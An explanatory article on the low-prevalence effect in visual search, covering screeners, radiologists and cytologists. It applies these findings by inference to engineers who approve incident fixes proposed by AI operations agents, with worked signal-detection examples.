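# The low-prevalence effect and missed errors when engineers approve AI-proposed incident fixes

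## How does an AI's proposed fix reach an engineer, and what can the engineer get wrong?

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a search target more often when it is rare. It occurs in laboratory search tasks and among trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

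Companies run AI systems that investigate faults in their online services and propose repairs, and an engineer often has to approve a repair before it goes ahead. This task looks similar to screening because, if the AI is usually right, wrong proposals are rare targets. Nobody appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect in engineers who approve such repairs, so applying the screening results to them is an inference.

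### From the alert to the proposal

A company that runs an online service keeps an engineer on call, ready to respond within minutes, at any hour, when monitoring software raises an alert. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping large services running), gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. These times are short because availability targets are strict. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. The chapter defines an incident as a sequence of events and alerts with a single root cause.

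Most incidents call for one of a few standard fixes. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, list four:

- A rollback returns the software to an earlier version.
- A restart stops the failing program and launches it again.
- Draining traffic sends users' requests to a healthy site.
- Adding capacity puts more copies of the program to work.

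According to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, the most important property of such fixes is that an engineer can use them without fully understanding the outage. Engineers stop the damage first and look for the cause later. This saves time, but whoever judges the fix may have to do so before anyone knows what broke.

An AI operations agent investigates faults in running services and proposes or carries out fixes. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the company's agent, AI Operator. When an alert fires, a separate system takes about two minutes to collect logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, and attaches them to the alert. AI Operator then runs several investigations in parallel, forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, and selects a fix. It can't run the fix directly. A control program called Actus turns the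 request into a concrete plan, does a dry run, and checks that the plan addresses an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action. After the fix runs, AI Operator waits for a set period and starts a new investigation if the incident continues.

Whether a person sees the plan before it runs depends on what Google calls the autonomy level. At L0 people do everything. At L1 software monitors and investigates, while a person decides and acts. At L2 the agent can carry out a fix only after a person approves it. At L3 it acts without approval in well-defined situations, and at L4 it would manage whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. If the risk score is high or the state of the service looks abnormal, Actus can also lower a request from L3 to L2, which sends an approval request to an engineer. Microsoft's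 documentation page *Run modes* also describes an approval step for its own agent. In the default mode, "Review", the agent proposes an action on the company's cloud infrastructure, and a person presses Approve or Deny.

Automatic checks probably remove some wrong fixes before anyone reads them, which makes wrong fixes rarer in the engineer's queue. But sending only critical or risky cases to the engineer probably makes wrong fixes more common there. It's unclear which effect is larger, so an agent's error rate over all incidents could be a poor guide to its error rate among the fixes an engineer reviews.

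### One rollback, four outcomes

In an invented case, an online shop's order service begins to return errors at 02:10, 40 minutes after the release of version 42. The agent links the errors to the release and proposes a rollback to version 41. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, but version 42 also changed the database to store new orders in a compressed format that version 41 can't read. After a rollback, the shop would lose access to every order it had taken since 01:30.

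Real rollbacks fail this way. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes to how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason a rollback is impossible, and uses compressed data as an example. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that when dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, returning to an old version can also remove the bug fixes and security patches released in between. According to O'Reilly, far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and learn otherwise during an outage.

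Now suppose that the engineer (the approver) can't tell at first whether version 42 touched the database. If it didn't, the rollback is a correct fix. If it did, the rollback is a wrong fix, meaning one that would fail to solve the incident or would cause new harm. The approver can accept or reject in either case, which gives four outcomes:

- The rollback is correct and the approver accepts it. This is a correct approval. The errors stop, and the price is the minute or two that it took to read the proposal.
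- The rollback is correct and the approver rejects it. This is a false alarm. The service stays broken while the approver hunts for another fix or comes back round to the same one. Fifteen minutes of that would use up more than a whole quarter's downtime at 99.99%.
- The rollback is wrong and the approver accepts it. This is a miss. The shop now has unreadable orders, and somebody has to work out that the repair caused them.
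- The rollback is wrong and the approver rejects it. This is a correct rejection. The orders are safe, though the service is still down and still needs a fix.

(Psychologists would call that last outcome a hit. In their papers "correct rejection" means a correct decision that no target is there, which is the opposite case.)

Some misses do much more harm than others. In a simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, the agent proposes a restart, and the engineer reads the plan, finds it solid and approves it. The restart fails because the real fault is a logic error in a recent configuration change. This is a miss by the definition above, but it does little harm because the agent detects the failure and the investigation moves on. A miss that loses orders could take days to repair. The harm from a false alarm is more predictable because it is mainly extra downtime, which Google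 counts in "Bad Customer Minutes". O'Reilly describes the period when users can see an outage as the most expensive part, so an approver can't simply reject every fix that looks slightly odd.

### Why 99% accuracy can mean that nobody is checking

Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for, which here means the share of proposed fixes that are wrong. The miss rate is the share of wrong fixes that the engineer misses. When wrong fixes are rare, dividing misses by all fixes reviewed would give a much lower figure.

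Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 fixes and 10 of them are wrong, a prevalence of 1%. This rate is assumed for the arithmetic, not measured. The table gives counts for three invented approvers who review the same 1,000 fixes.

| Approver | Correct fixes approved | Correct fixes rejected (false alarms) | Wrong fixes rejected | Wrong fixes approved (misses) | Miss rate | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
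| Suspicious | 970 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 30% | 97.7% |
| Reluctant to reject | 985 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 99.0% |
| Accepts everything | 990 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 99.0% |

The approver who accepts everything is right 99% of the time but misses all ten wrong fixes. The suspicious approver catches seven of them but has the lowest accuracy of the three, because the 20 false alarms outnumber the extra catches. A manager who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the suspicious approver was the worst of the three.

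Two further measures separate an approver's ability from an approver's readiness to object. They come from signal detection theory, the standard framework in this field, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, used to combine results from 29 publications. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer demands before reporting a target. With H for the share of wrong fixes that the approver rejects and F for the share of correct fixes that the approver rejects, the formulas are:

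d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the suspicious approver, H is 7/10 and F is 20/990, so d′ is about 2.57 and c is about 0.76. For the reluctant approver, H is 5/10 and F is 5/990, so d′ is the same but c is about 1.29. The equal d′ means the two approvers are equally good at telling right fixes from wrong ones. The reluctant one wants more evidence before rejecting a fix, and so raises 15 fewer false alarms but misses two more wrong fixes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports the same pattern in baggage search, where hits and false alarms both fall when targets become rare.

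The formulas give no usable value for an approver who accepts everything. That person might be unable to spot a wrong fix, or might be able to but not be looking, and a log that contains only approvals isn't enough to tell which. The remedy depends on which is true. Poor sensitivity calls for better evidence in the proposal, such as a line that lists the database changes in version 42, whereas a high criterion means that the approver may have had a doubt and accepted the fix anyway.

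### How far approval resembles baggage screening

Approving AI-proposed fixes resembles screening for cancer or checking airport baggage, most obviously because the targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues put prevalence well below 1% in both kinds of screening, and an agent good enough to deploy could plausibly bring wrong fixes down to a similar range. The decision also repeats, with the same answer nearly every time, and the reviewer controls the pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts screening with older experiments on vigilance, in which the signal appeared briefly and vanished. A screener has a complex image that stays until the screener moves on, and a proposal likewise stays on the approver's screen. In both jobs, a person can miss the target by stopping too soon.

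Approvers get nearly the opposite feedback from baggage screeners. A screener who passes a dangerous bag may never find out, while a search of a flagged bag soon exposes a false alarm. If an approver accepts a restart that does nothing, the alert keeps firing and reveals the miss within minutes. If the approver rejects a correct rollback, probably nobody ever runs it, so the false alarm stays hidden. Some misses also stay hidden for a long time, as in baggage screening. The shop's errors might stop after the rollback, and the missing orders might surface only when customers complain. These differences matter because, in the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, feedback changes how much evidence people demand before they report a target.

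Approving a fix differs from screening more than it resembles it, because an approver has to read and reason rather than just look. The rollback proposal may contain nothing that looks wrong, since the decisive fact is in the release notes for version 42, which the approver has to think to check. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, and none required people to judge whether an argument holds.

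The approver also starts with the agent's recommended fix and its reasons for it. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion to the white paper, requires Google's agents to explain which options they considered and rejected as well. That could help an approver see an alternative, or it could make a wrong fix more persuasive. The basic search experiments mostly involve people searching images unaided, which is a different task from checking a machine's conclusion.

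Approvers see few cases. Google's on-call chapter sets a ceiling of two incidents per 12-hour shift and expects the usual number per day to be zero. (The chapter is from the handbook's first edition, now ten years old; Beyer and Huska (2026), in *SRE book second edition*, announced a rewritten edition.) *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed a busier team at Amazon Web Services, whose agent commented on each new ticket with a median delay of 36 seconds. The team received 232 tickets in 17 weeks, or about 14 a week, and eight engineers took weekly turns on call. If every ticket had brought one proposed fix and 1% of the fixes had been wrong, each engineer would have seen a wrong one slightly less than once a year. Some search experiments allow 8 to 12 seconds per trial, so a participant gets through 14 cases in under three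 minutes. Low volume should spare approvers the fatigue of reviewing many cases in a row, but it also gives them very little practice at recognizing a wrong fix.

Finally, an approver decides while the service is broken, and if the fix is correct, every minute spent checking it adds a minute of downtime. According to the on-call chapter, stress pushes engineers towards habit. In its example, an alert fires for the fourth time in a week, and because an outside system caused the previous three, the engineer is tempted to blame that system again without looking. Engineers may well take the same shortcut with an agent that was right the last three times, although this is an inference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI assistants, mostly for coding. Practitioners reported that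 their scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. In an outage, the consequences can encourage more scrutiny while time pressure discourages it. These are self-reports, and people may check less than they think they do.

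## How much more often are rare targets missed than common ones?

In the best-known experiment on prevalence, volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Trained searchers mostly show a smaller rise, and a few studies of them found none. All of these people were searching images, so the figures are only a rough guide for engineers who approve fixes.

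### The founding experiment

In psychologists' standard visual search task, half the images contain a target, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. By contrast, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment based on a simplified version of baggage screening. Participants viewed images of jumbled objects against a noisy background and decided whether each image contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, when half the images contained one, 16% at 10% prevalence, and 30% at 1%.

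The task and the difficulty of spotting the tools stayed the same while prevalence changed, so it's hard to attribute the extra misses to anything else. A laboratory allows this kind of control, but its volunteers lose nothing by missing a tool, and testing low prevalence takes many images. At 1%, a participant has to go through 2,000 images to meet 20 targets. If the true miss rate is 30%, one person's estimate from those 20 targets still has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. At the breast-screening rate of 0.3%, meeting 20 targets would take nearly 7,000 images.

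The 30% figure is also specific to this task. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, miss rates among untrained searchers can reach or exceed 40% at a prevalence of 10% or below. Harder images produce more misses at any prevalence, so comparing the rates between conditions is more informative than looking at either rate alone.

The miss rate also appears to rise by a similar amount each time prevalence falls by the same factor. It rises by 9 points when prevalence falls fivefold, from 50% to 10%, and by 14 points when prevalence falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%. Both work out to 13 or 14 points per tenfold fall. Three measurements can't establish a curve, but these are close to a logarithmic one. On such a curve, a fall from 2% to 1% raises the miss rate as much as a fall from 50% to 25%.

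### Rarer than one in a hundred

In Kedlin's phone game Airport Scanner, players examine simulated X-rays of carry-on bags and pick out illegal items, from scissors and water bottles to guns and dynamite. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used anonymous records of play to compare how often each kind of item appeared with how often players found it. They describe the data as "millions of trials". The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives a figure of about 200 million, far more than a laboratory could run.

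The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed these rare items 73% of the time. They missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Mitroff and Biggs fitted a logarithmic curve to the relation. Such a curve has the form

D = a + b log₁₀(f)

where D is the share of appearances in which players detect an item, f is how frequently the item appears, and a and b are constants that the data determine. Each tenfold fall in f lowers D by the same amount, b. The adjusted R² was 0.92, which means that the curve accounts for roughly 92% of the variation in detection between items. It can't hold all the way down, because at some frequency it would predict a detection rate below zero.

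Miss rates rose much more steeply in the game as items became rarer than the laboratory results would suggest. If the miss rate of Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's volunteers had kept rising by 14 percentage points with each tenfold fall in prevalence, they would have missed about 44% of tools at a prevalence of 0.1%. Players missed 73% of items in roughly that range, even though they did better than the volunteers on items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

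Part of the difference may come from what Mitroff and Biggs compared. Laboratory studies made the same targets rarer, whereas the game's rare and common items were different objects, and some objects are harder to recognize than others. If the game's designers made the hard items rare, the curve would exaggerate the effect of rarity. The very close fit makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out, since items could get steadily harder to recognize as they get rarer. Players are also unpaid, can stop whenever they like, and have no passengers to protect. *What can 1 billion trials tell us about visual search?* (Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues, 2015) argues for using the game because it can help answer questions that laboratory studies can't. That seems right for the general shape of the curve at very low target rates, but less so for a professional's exact miss rate at those rates.

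The game's more useful lesson is probably that people can miss rare kinds of target even when they regularly find others. If 48 of the 78 kinds of illegal item each appeared at least 0.15% of the time, players met at least 7 illegal items for every 100 bags. They still missed most of the items that seldom came up. Mitroff's explanation, in the Association's article, is that searchers are sensitive to how often each individual target appears and give low priority to those that almost never do.

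The same arithmetic applies in medicine. Mitroff and Biggs put the cancer rate in mammography at about 0.5%, but architectural distortion, a specific sign of possible cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. A radiologist who reliably spots the usual signs could still be poor at spotting that one. *Use-inspired basic research* describes an extreme case in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules and only four reported an image of a gorilla that experimenters had inserted. The experiment had no comparison in which gorillas were common, so it can't measure an effect of prevalence, but it does show that trained searchers can overlook something they don't expect.

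An agent's overall error rate could therefore be a misleading guide to risk for an approver. Suppose that 5% of proposed fixes are wrong, and that nearly all of these are restarts that do nothing, but one wrong fix in 50 is a rollback that makes customer data unreadable. That rollback then makes up 0.1% of proposals. The Amazon team in the previous section handled 14 tickets a week, so with one proposal per ticket, it would see the rollback about once every 16 months. If approvers respond to the frequency of each kind of error, as the players did, regularly rejecting useless restarts would do little to help them catch the rollback. This is an inference, and the numbers are invented, but it's a reason to ask which kinds of wrong fix are rare as well as how rare wrong fixes are overall.

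### Airport officers and covert tests

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested whether professionals do better than students and phone players, who have little training and nothing at stake. As part of the final evaluation after their training, 125 new US airport security officers searched simulated bags. In the first three blocks of bags, at most 5% contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat, and the officers learned after each bag whether they had been right. They detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth block.

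This is good evidence that training and an incentive to do well don't eliminate the effect, but weaker evidence of its size. The high-prevalence block always came last of the four and was the only one with feedback, so practice and feedback may explain part of the improvement. The officers were also new to the job, so we can't tell from this experiment how ten years at a checkpoint would change the effect.

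Reported miss rates for airport screening are much higher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a figure as high as 95%, citing a 2015 ABC News report by Fishel and colleagues on tests by the US Department of Homeland Security. Undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

The 67 failures in 70 attempts don't show how large the low-prevalence effect is, because nobody ran the same attempts at a checkpoint where weapons were common. The testers were also trying to get the items through, and an item hidden by someone who knows the procedures may be hard to find at any prevalence. A covert test also measures the whole checkpoint, of which searching X-ray images is only one part. In one attempt, an alarm went off and an officer patted the tester down but missed the fake explosive taped to the tester's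 back. Rarity is an unlikely explanation for that failure, because the alarm had already given the officer reason to expect something. To isolate the effect of rarity, the department would have to send the same items, hidden in the same way, past comparable officers at two different rates.

A company that tests its approvers with planted wrong fixes would face the same problem. If approvers missed most of them, the company wouldn't yet know whether they missed them because the wrong fixes were rare or because they were subtle.

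### Cytologists and radiologists

Cytologists examine cells under a microscope for signs of disease, and in cervical screening nearly all the samples they see are normal. In *Prevalence of abnormalities influences cytologists' error rates in screening for cervical cancer*, Evans, Tambouret and colleagues (2011) showed photographs of cervical cells to two groups of working cytologists, one in Boston and one in Rhode Island. Abnormal cells appeared in 50% of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. The Boston group missed 17% of abnormalities when they were common and 30% when they were rare. The Rhode Island group, which also had to mark where the abnormality was, missed 27% and 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so the difference between their miss rates means little. The important result is that the miss rate rose within each group, even though the participants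 examined cells like these in their jobs.

But the cytologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the question in a working breast-screening clinic. Such research is rare because it is hard to arrange. A patient whose cancer a radiologist misses may go home, and the researcher never learns of the miss. The researchers therefore needed cases whose correct answers they already knew, and they had to add them to the day's work without the radiologists noticing.

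The researchers chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the negative cases had stayed clear for at least two years. Over nine months, the researchers inserted these cases, under fictitious names, into the normal workflow of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. The radiologists had 5 to 30 years' experience and had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. The cases were added slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer in the radiologists' daily work rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

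Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours. This time half the cases had cancer, and they knew they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers (15 of 50) in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, a statistically significant difference. The laboratory figure excludes any case that a radiologist had already seen in the clinic. The false alarm rate on normal cases was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but this difference wasn't significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so all 15 were detectable.

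The comparison is flawed because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues discuss. They would have preferred to vary prevalence alone, but radiologists in a screening clinic would know something was wrong if even a tenth of the patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

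That argument is reasonable, but it leaves out another possible explanation. Flagging a real patient leads to further tests, worry and cost, while flagging a case in a study doesn't affect anyone's care. Radiologists might flag more cases in a laboratory for that reason alone. They would then find more cancers and raise more false alarms, which is the pattern Evans and colleagues observed. The study gives strong evidence that experts miss findable cancers in their normal work, and somewhat weaker evidence that rarity is the reason.

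The 30% figure also isn't the hospital's true miss rate, because the researchers deliberately included cases of varying difficulty, and some of the cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal. One of the researchers repeats this warning in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, and suggests that low prevalence might account for something like half of the cancers that screening misses. The study's own figures would give 60%, since the miss rate was 30% in the hospital and 12% in the laboratory. Both estimates assume that prevalence explains the whole difference between the two settings.

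Here are the four comparisons for which both miss rates are available:

| Searchers | Prevalence when common | Prevalence when rare | Missed when common | Missed when rare | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated baggage | 50% | 1% | 7% | 30% | 23 | 4.3 |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 50% (laboratory) | about 1% (clinic) | 12% | 30% | 18 | 2.5 |
| Cytologists, Boston | 50% | 2% or 5% | 17% | 30% | 13 | 1.8 |
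| Cytologists, Rhode Island | 50% | 2% or 5% | 27% | 42% | 15 | 1.6 |

The ratios vary much more than the percentage-point increases. The volunteers' miss rate rose fourfold largely because they missed so few tools when tools were common. The cytologists' abnormalities were also less rare than the volunteers' tools, which would explain some of the remaining gap if miss rates follow a logarithmic curve. So the table doesn't show that expertise protects people. The table is also a reason for caution about the "fourfold" figure that people often quote for this effect. That figure can't be used to estimate an approver's miss rate without a baseline, and nobody knows what share of wrong fixes an approver would miss if half of all proposals were wrong.

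How rare a target is also depends on what counts as one. A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram decides whether the patient needs more tests rather than diagnosing cancer. *How one block of trials influences the next* puts cancer at about 0.5% of screening images but findings suspicious enough to require more testing at 5–10% of cases, so what the radiologist has to report is ten to twenty times as common as cancer. Approvers may be in a similar position. If 1% of proposed fixes are wrong but 10% deserve a question before they go ahead, an approver who sees the job as spotting questionable fixes has a much more common target than one who sees it as spotting wrong ones. It is not known whether this would change the miss rate.

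### Studies that found no effect, or a different one

Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, varied the prevalence of abnormalities from 2% to 28% and found no significant change in how accurately readers interpreted the images. The range was wide enough for an effect to appear, since a fourteenfold drop in prevalence would have added about 16 points to the readers' miss rate if they had followed the volunteers' curve.

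The most likely explanation is that Gur and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends on how well the reader ranks the cases, not on how suspicious a case must be before the reader reports it. The suspicious and reluctant approvers in the previous section would therefore have the same AUC, although one missed 30% of the wrong fixes and the other 50%.

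Evans and colleagues find some direct support for this interpretation in a 2008 reanalysis by Gur's team of its own data. Readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in the criterion. So a radiologist could remain just as able to tell sick from healthy and still miss more disease when it is rare.

The mammogram study fits this account less well. Putting its miss and false-alarm rates into the formulas from the previous section gives a criterion of about −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report in the clinic. But sensitivity also fell, from about 1.79 to 1.37. These figures are rough because they pool different readers and the change in false alarms could be due to chance. If the fall in sensitivity is real, it could come from rarity or the interruptions and workload of a real clinic, which the laboratory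 session lacked.

Other studies have changed how many abnormalities radiologists expect rather than how many they see. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two experiments by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists. The radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, always including 15 abnormal ones. The researchers usually told them beforehand to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. Radiologists who expected few abnormalities spent 8–10 seconds on each normal image, and those who expected many spent 17–18 seconds. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report that higher expectations also lengthened the search in earlier eye-tracking work on chest X-rays, but made no difference to accuracy.

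A single number from a researcher could roughly halve the time an expert spent looking. Accuracy held up, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the lowest expectation was 30%. No radiologist in these experiments believed that abnormalities were rare, or sat through hundreds of normal images in a row. The result is still relevant to approvers, who may read in a product announcement that their agent is right 99% of the time before they have seen it propose anything. If they respond as the radiologists did, that figure alone would shorten their checks, though this too is an inference.

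In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, ten radiologists looked for several kinds of lesion, which ranged in prevalence from 2% to 40%, and missed the most common kind more often. The low-prevalence effect predicts the opposite, but the group was small and the lesions differed in more than frequency. Some are easier to see, and some are so dangerous that radiologists have learned never to overlook them. The result suggests that knowing which targets matter can sometimes outweigh their rarity. If the same is true of approvers, an engineer who once lost a database to a bad rollback might stay alert to that kind of fix however rarely it came up.

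In *Hip fracture or not?*, medical practitioners judged whether X-rays showed a broken hip. When fractures were rare, experts such as radiologists and orthopedic specialists became less willing to report one, as the usual account predicts, but novices, who included pediatricians, dentists and neurologists, became more likely to do so. On-call rotations also mix engineers who wrote a service with engineers who joined the team last month, so a long run of correct fixes may not push both groups towards approval.

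## Why do people miss rare targets?

People miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report one. Some misses are hasty keypresses, some are failures to recognize a target in plain view, and some happen when attention wanders. In some conditions, rarity instead leads people to report targets that aren't there. The remedies differ by cause, so it matters which cause leads an engineer to miss an error in a proposed fix.

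### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

A searcher has to judge each item they inspect and decide when to stop looking. The criterion, introduced in the first section, governs those judgments. The quitting threshold is how long or how thoroughly the searcher looks before deciding that nothing is there.

People can miss rare targets because they give up searching sooner or because they use a stricter criterion for reporting a target, so we can't identify the cause from the miss rate alone. Giving up sooner makes "absent" answers faster, while a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, as it did for the reluctant approver in the first section.

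In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested a simpler explanation, that people who press "absent" nearly every time might just get fast at it and make mistakes because of their speed. If so, very common targets should produce fast, careless "present" answers. They raised prevalence to 98% in a simulated baggage search. False alarms rose, but "present" answers got no faster. The rare "absent" answers became much slower, as if people who expected a target were reluctant to stop looking for it.

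In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the wave, but sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not. A single overall criterion can't easily explain why only the "absent" answers changed speed. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence shifts both the criterion for each item and the quitting threshold.

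The evidence for a stricter criterion at low prevalence is very consistent. Caruso and colleagues compared low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) across 62 comparisons. The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while the average change in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The direction of the criterion shift is much more certain than its size. The size may be inflated, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, a pattern that can arise when striking results are more likely to be published. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

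Stopping early probably can't explain the whole effect, because on its own it should lower sensitivity. Suppose a thorough searcher finds 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. If the same person inspects only half of each image, both rates might halve, to 45% and 2.5%. Sensitivity (d′) would then fall from about 2.9 to 1.8, but the pooled studies show no such fall.

Yet many searchers never look at the target they miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an eye-tracking study at 10% prevalence in which searchers never looked at the target in 76% of misses. This is compatible with the pooled result because the 76% is a share of all misses at that prevalence. Some of those misses would have happened with common targets too, so the figure doesn't measure how much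 of the increase comes from stopping early.

People seem to learn when to stop searching from how quickly they usually find a target. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments that added a target to the display partway through a search without the participant noticing. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays with no target more than three seconds (about 25%) sooner than in a control experiment. They also inspected fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds.

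Becker and colleagues then tested a task that people could not end early, with no separate trials and no "absent" key. Shapes drifted across a screen for 24 minutes, and participants pressed a key whenever they saw a target. Targets appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. People missed a larger share of targets when they were rare, and the effect was about as large as with still images. The researchers suggest that rarity instead raises an activation threshold, roughly how strongly an item must attract attention before the searcher inspects it. If they are right, a person can watch a screen the whole time and still not examine the part that matters.

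### Pressing "absent" too soon

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that many searchers notice the rare target only after they have started to respond "absent". Twenty young adults searched arrays of 3 to 18 photographs for a tool. Half of them could press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer. Nobody received feedback. The table gives their miss rates.

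| Group | Tools in 50% of trials | Tools in 10% | Tools in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not correct | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Could correct, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Could correct, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, the ten people who could correct their answers were shown 200 tools in total. They missed about 54 at first, then corrected about 34 of those misses without being told they were wrong. Participants in the other group also seemed to notice some of their mistakes, since they answered more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before.

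In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting people correct themselves clearly removed most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. But the final miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and an experiment with ten people could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. Their conclusion that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves is therefore too strong.

The experiment also suggests that the criterion can rise because people get into the habit of pressing one button, not only because they judge more strictly. Putting the pooled rates for the group that couldn't correct into the formulas from the first section gives a d′ of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, while the criterion rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. The 1.4 is rough because it depends on about six false alarms. Although this is the pattern we would expect if people were demanding more evidence,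 the other group's corrections suggest that many of the misses were slips by people who had recognized the tool.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, gave people the same chance to correct themselves with realistic luggage images. This time the low-prevalence effect persisted, probably because a weapon in a packed bag is much harder to find than a tool among a few separate photographs. People can easily recognize the tool a moment late and correct themselves, but they can't correct a miss if they never noticed the weapon.

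Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty keypresses explain why radiologists miss disease. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, while their volunteers averaged less than three seconds a trial over 1,400 trials.

Slowing people down doesn't necessarily help either. Fleck and Mitroff discuss an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues penalized very fast answers with "speeding tickets". People slowed down, but their miss rates stayed fairly high. One explanation Fleck and Mitroff offer is that people just started each search later to avoid the penalty.

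### Looking at the target without recognizing it

A searcher can look straight at a target and still reject it. Peltier and Becker (2016) tracked people's eyes at high, medium and low prevalence, and sorted the misses by whether the person had inspected the target. As prevalence fell, people more often failed to recognize targets they had inspected. They also spent longer looking at targets and less time looking at everything else.

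The researchers explain this with a drift diffusion model, in which evidence about an item builds up until it reaches one of two limits, "target" or "not a target". If rarity moves the "target" limit further away and the other one closer, people will dismiss ordinary items quickly and take longer to accept real targets. They will also sometimes reject a real target because stray evidence reaches the nearer limit first. On this account, many recognition failures happen because people apply the stricter criterion to a single item, and they don't need a separate explanation.

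Peltier and Becker found the same pattern when items appeared one at a time in a rapid stream, where viewers can't choose which items to inspect or skip. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Hout, Walenchok and colleagues also used eye tracking and rapid streams, across four experiments. They found that people were more likely to look at a target and dismiss it when it was rare.

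In experiments that mix rare and common targets in one session, people have also missed a larger share of the rare ones. Tiredness or a habit of pressing "absent" can't easily explain this, because either should affect both kinds of target. In the second experiment by Becker and colleagues, participants searched the same displays for Ts and Ls, one at 10% prevalence and the other at 40%, and missed the rarer letter more often. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports a similar result for targets that differed from their surroundings in either color or orientation. People missed more of the orientation targets in sessions where color targets were more common. The reverse comparison wasn't informative, because people missed hardly any color targets.

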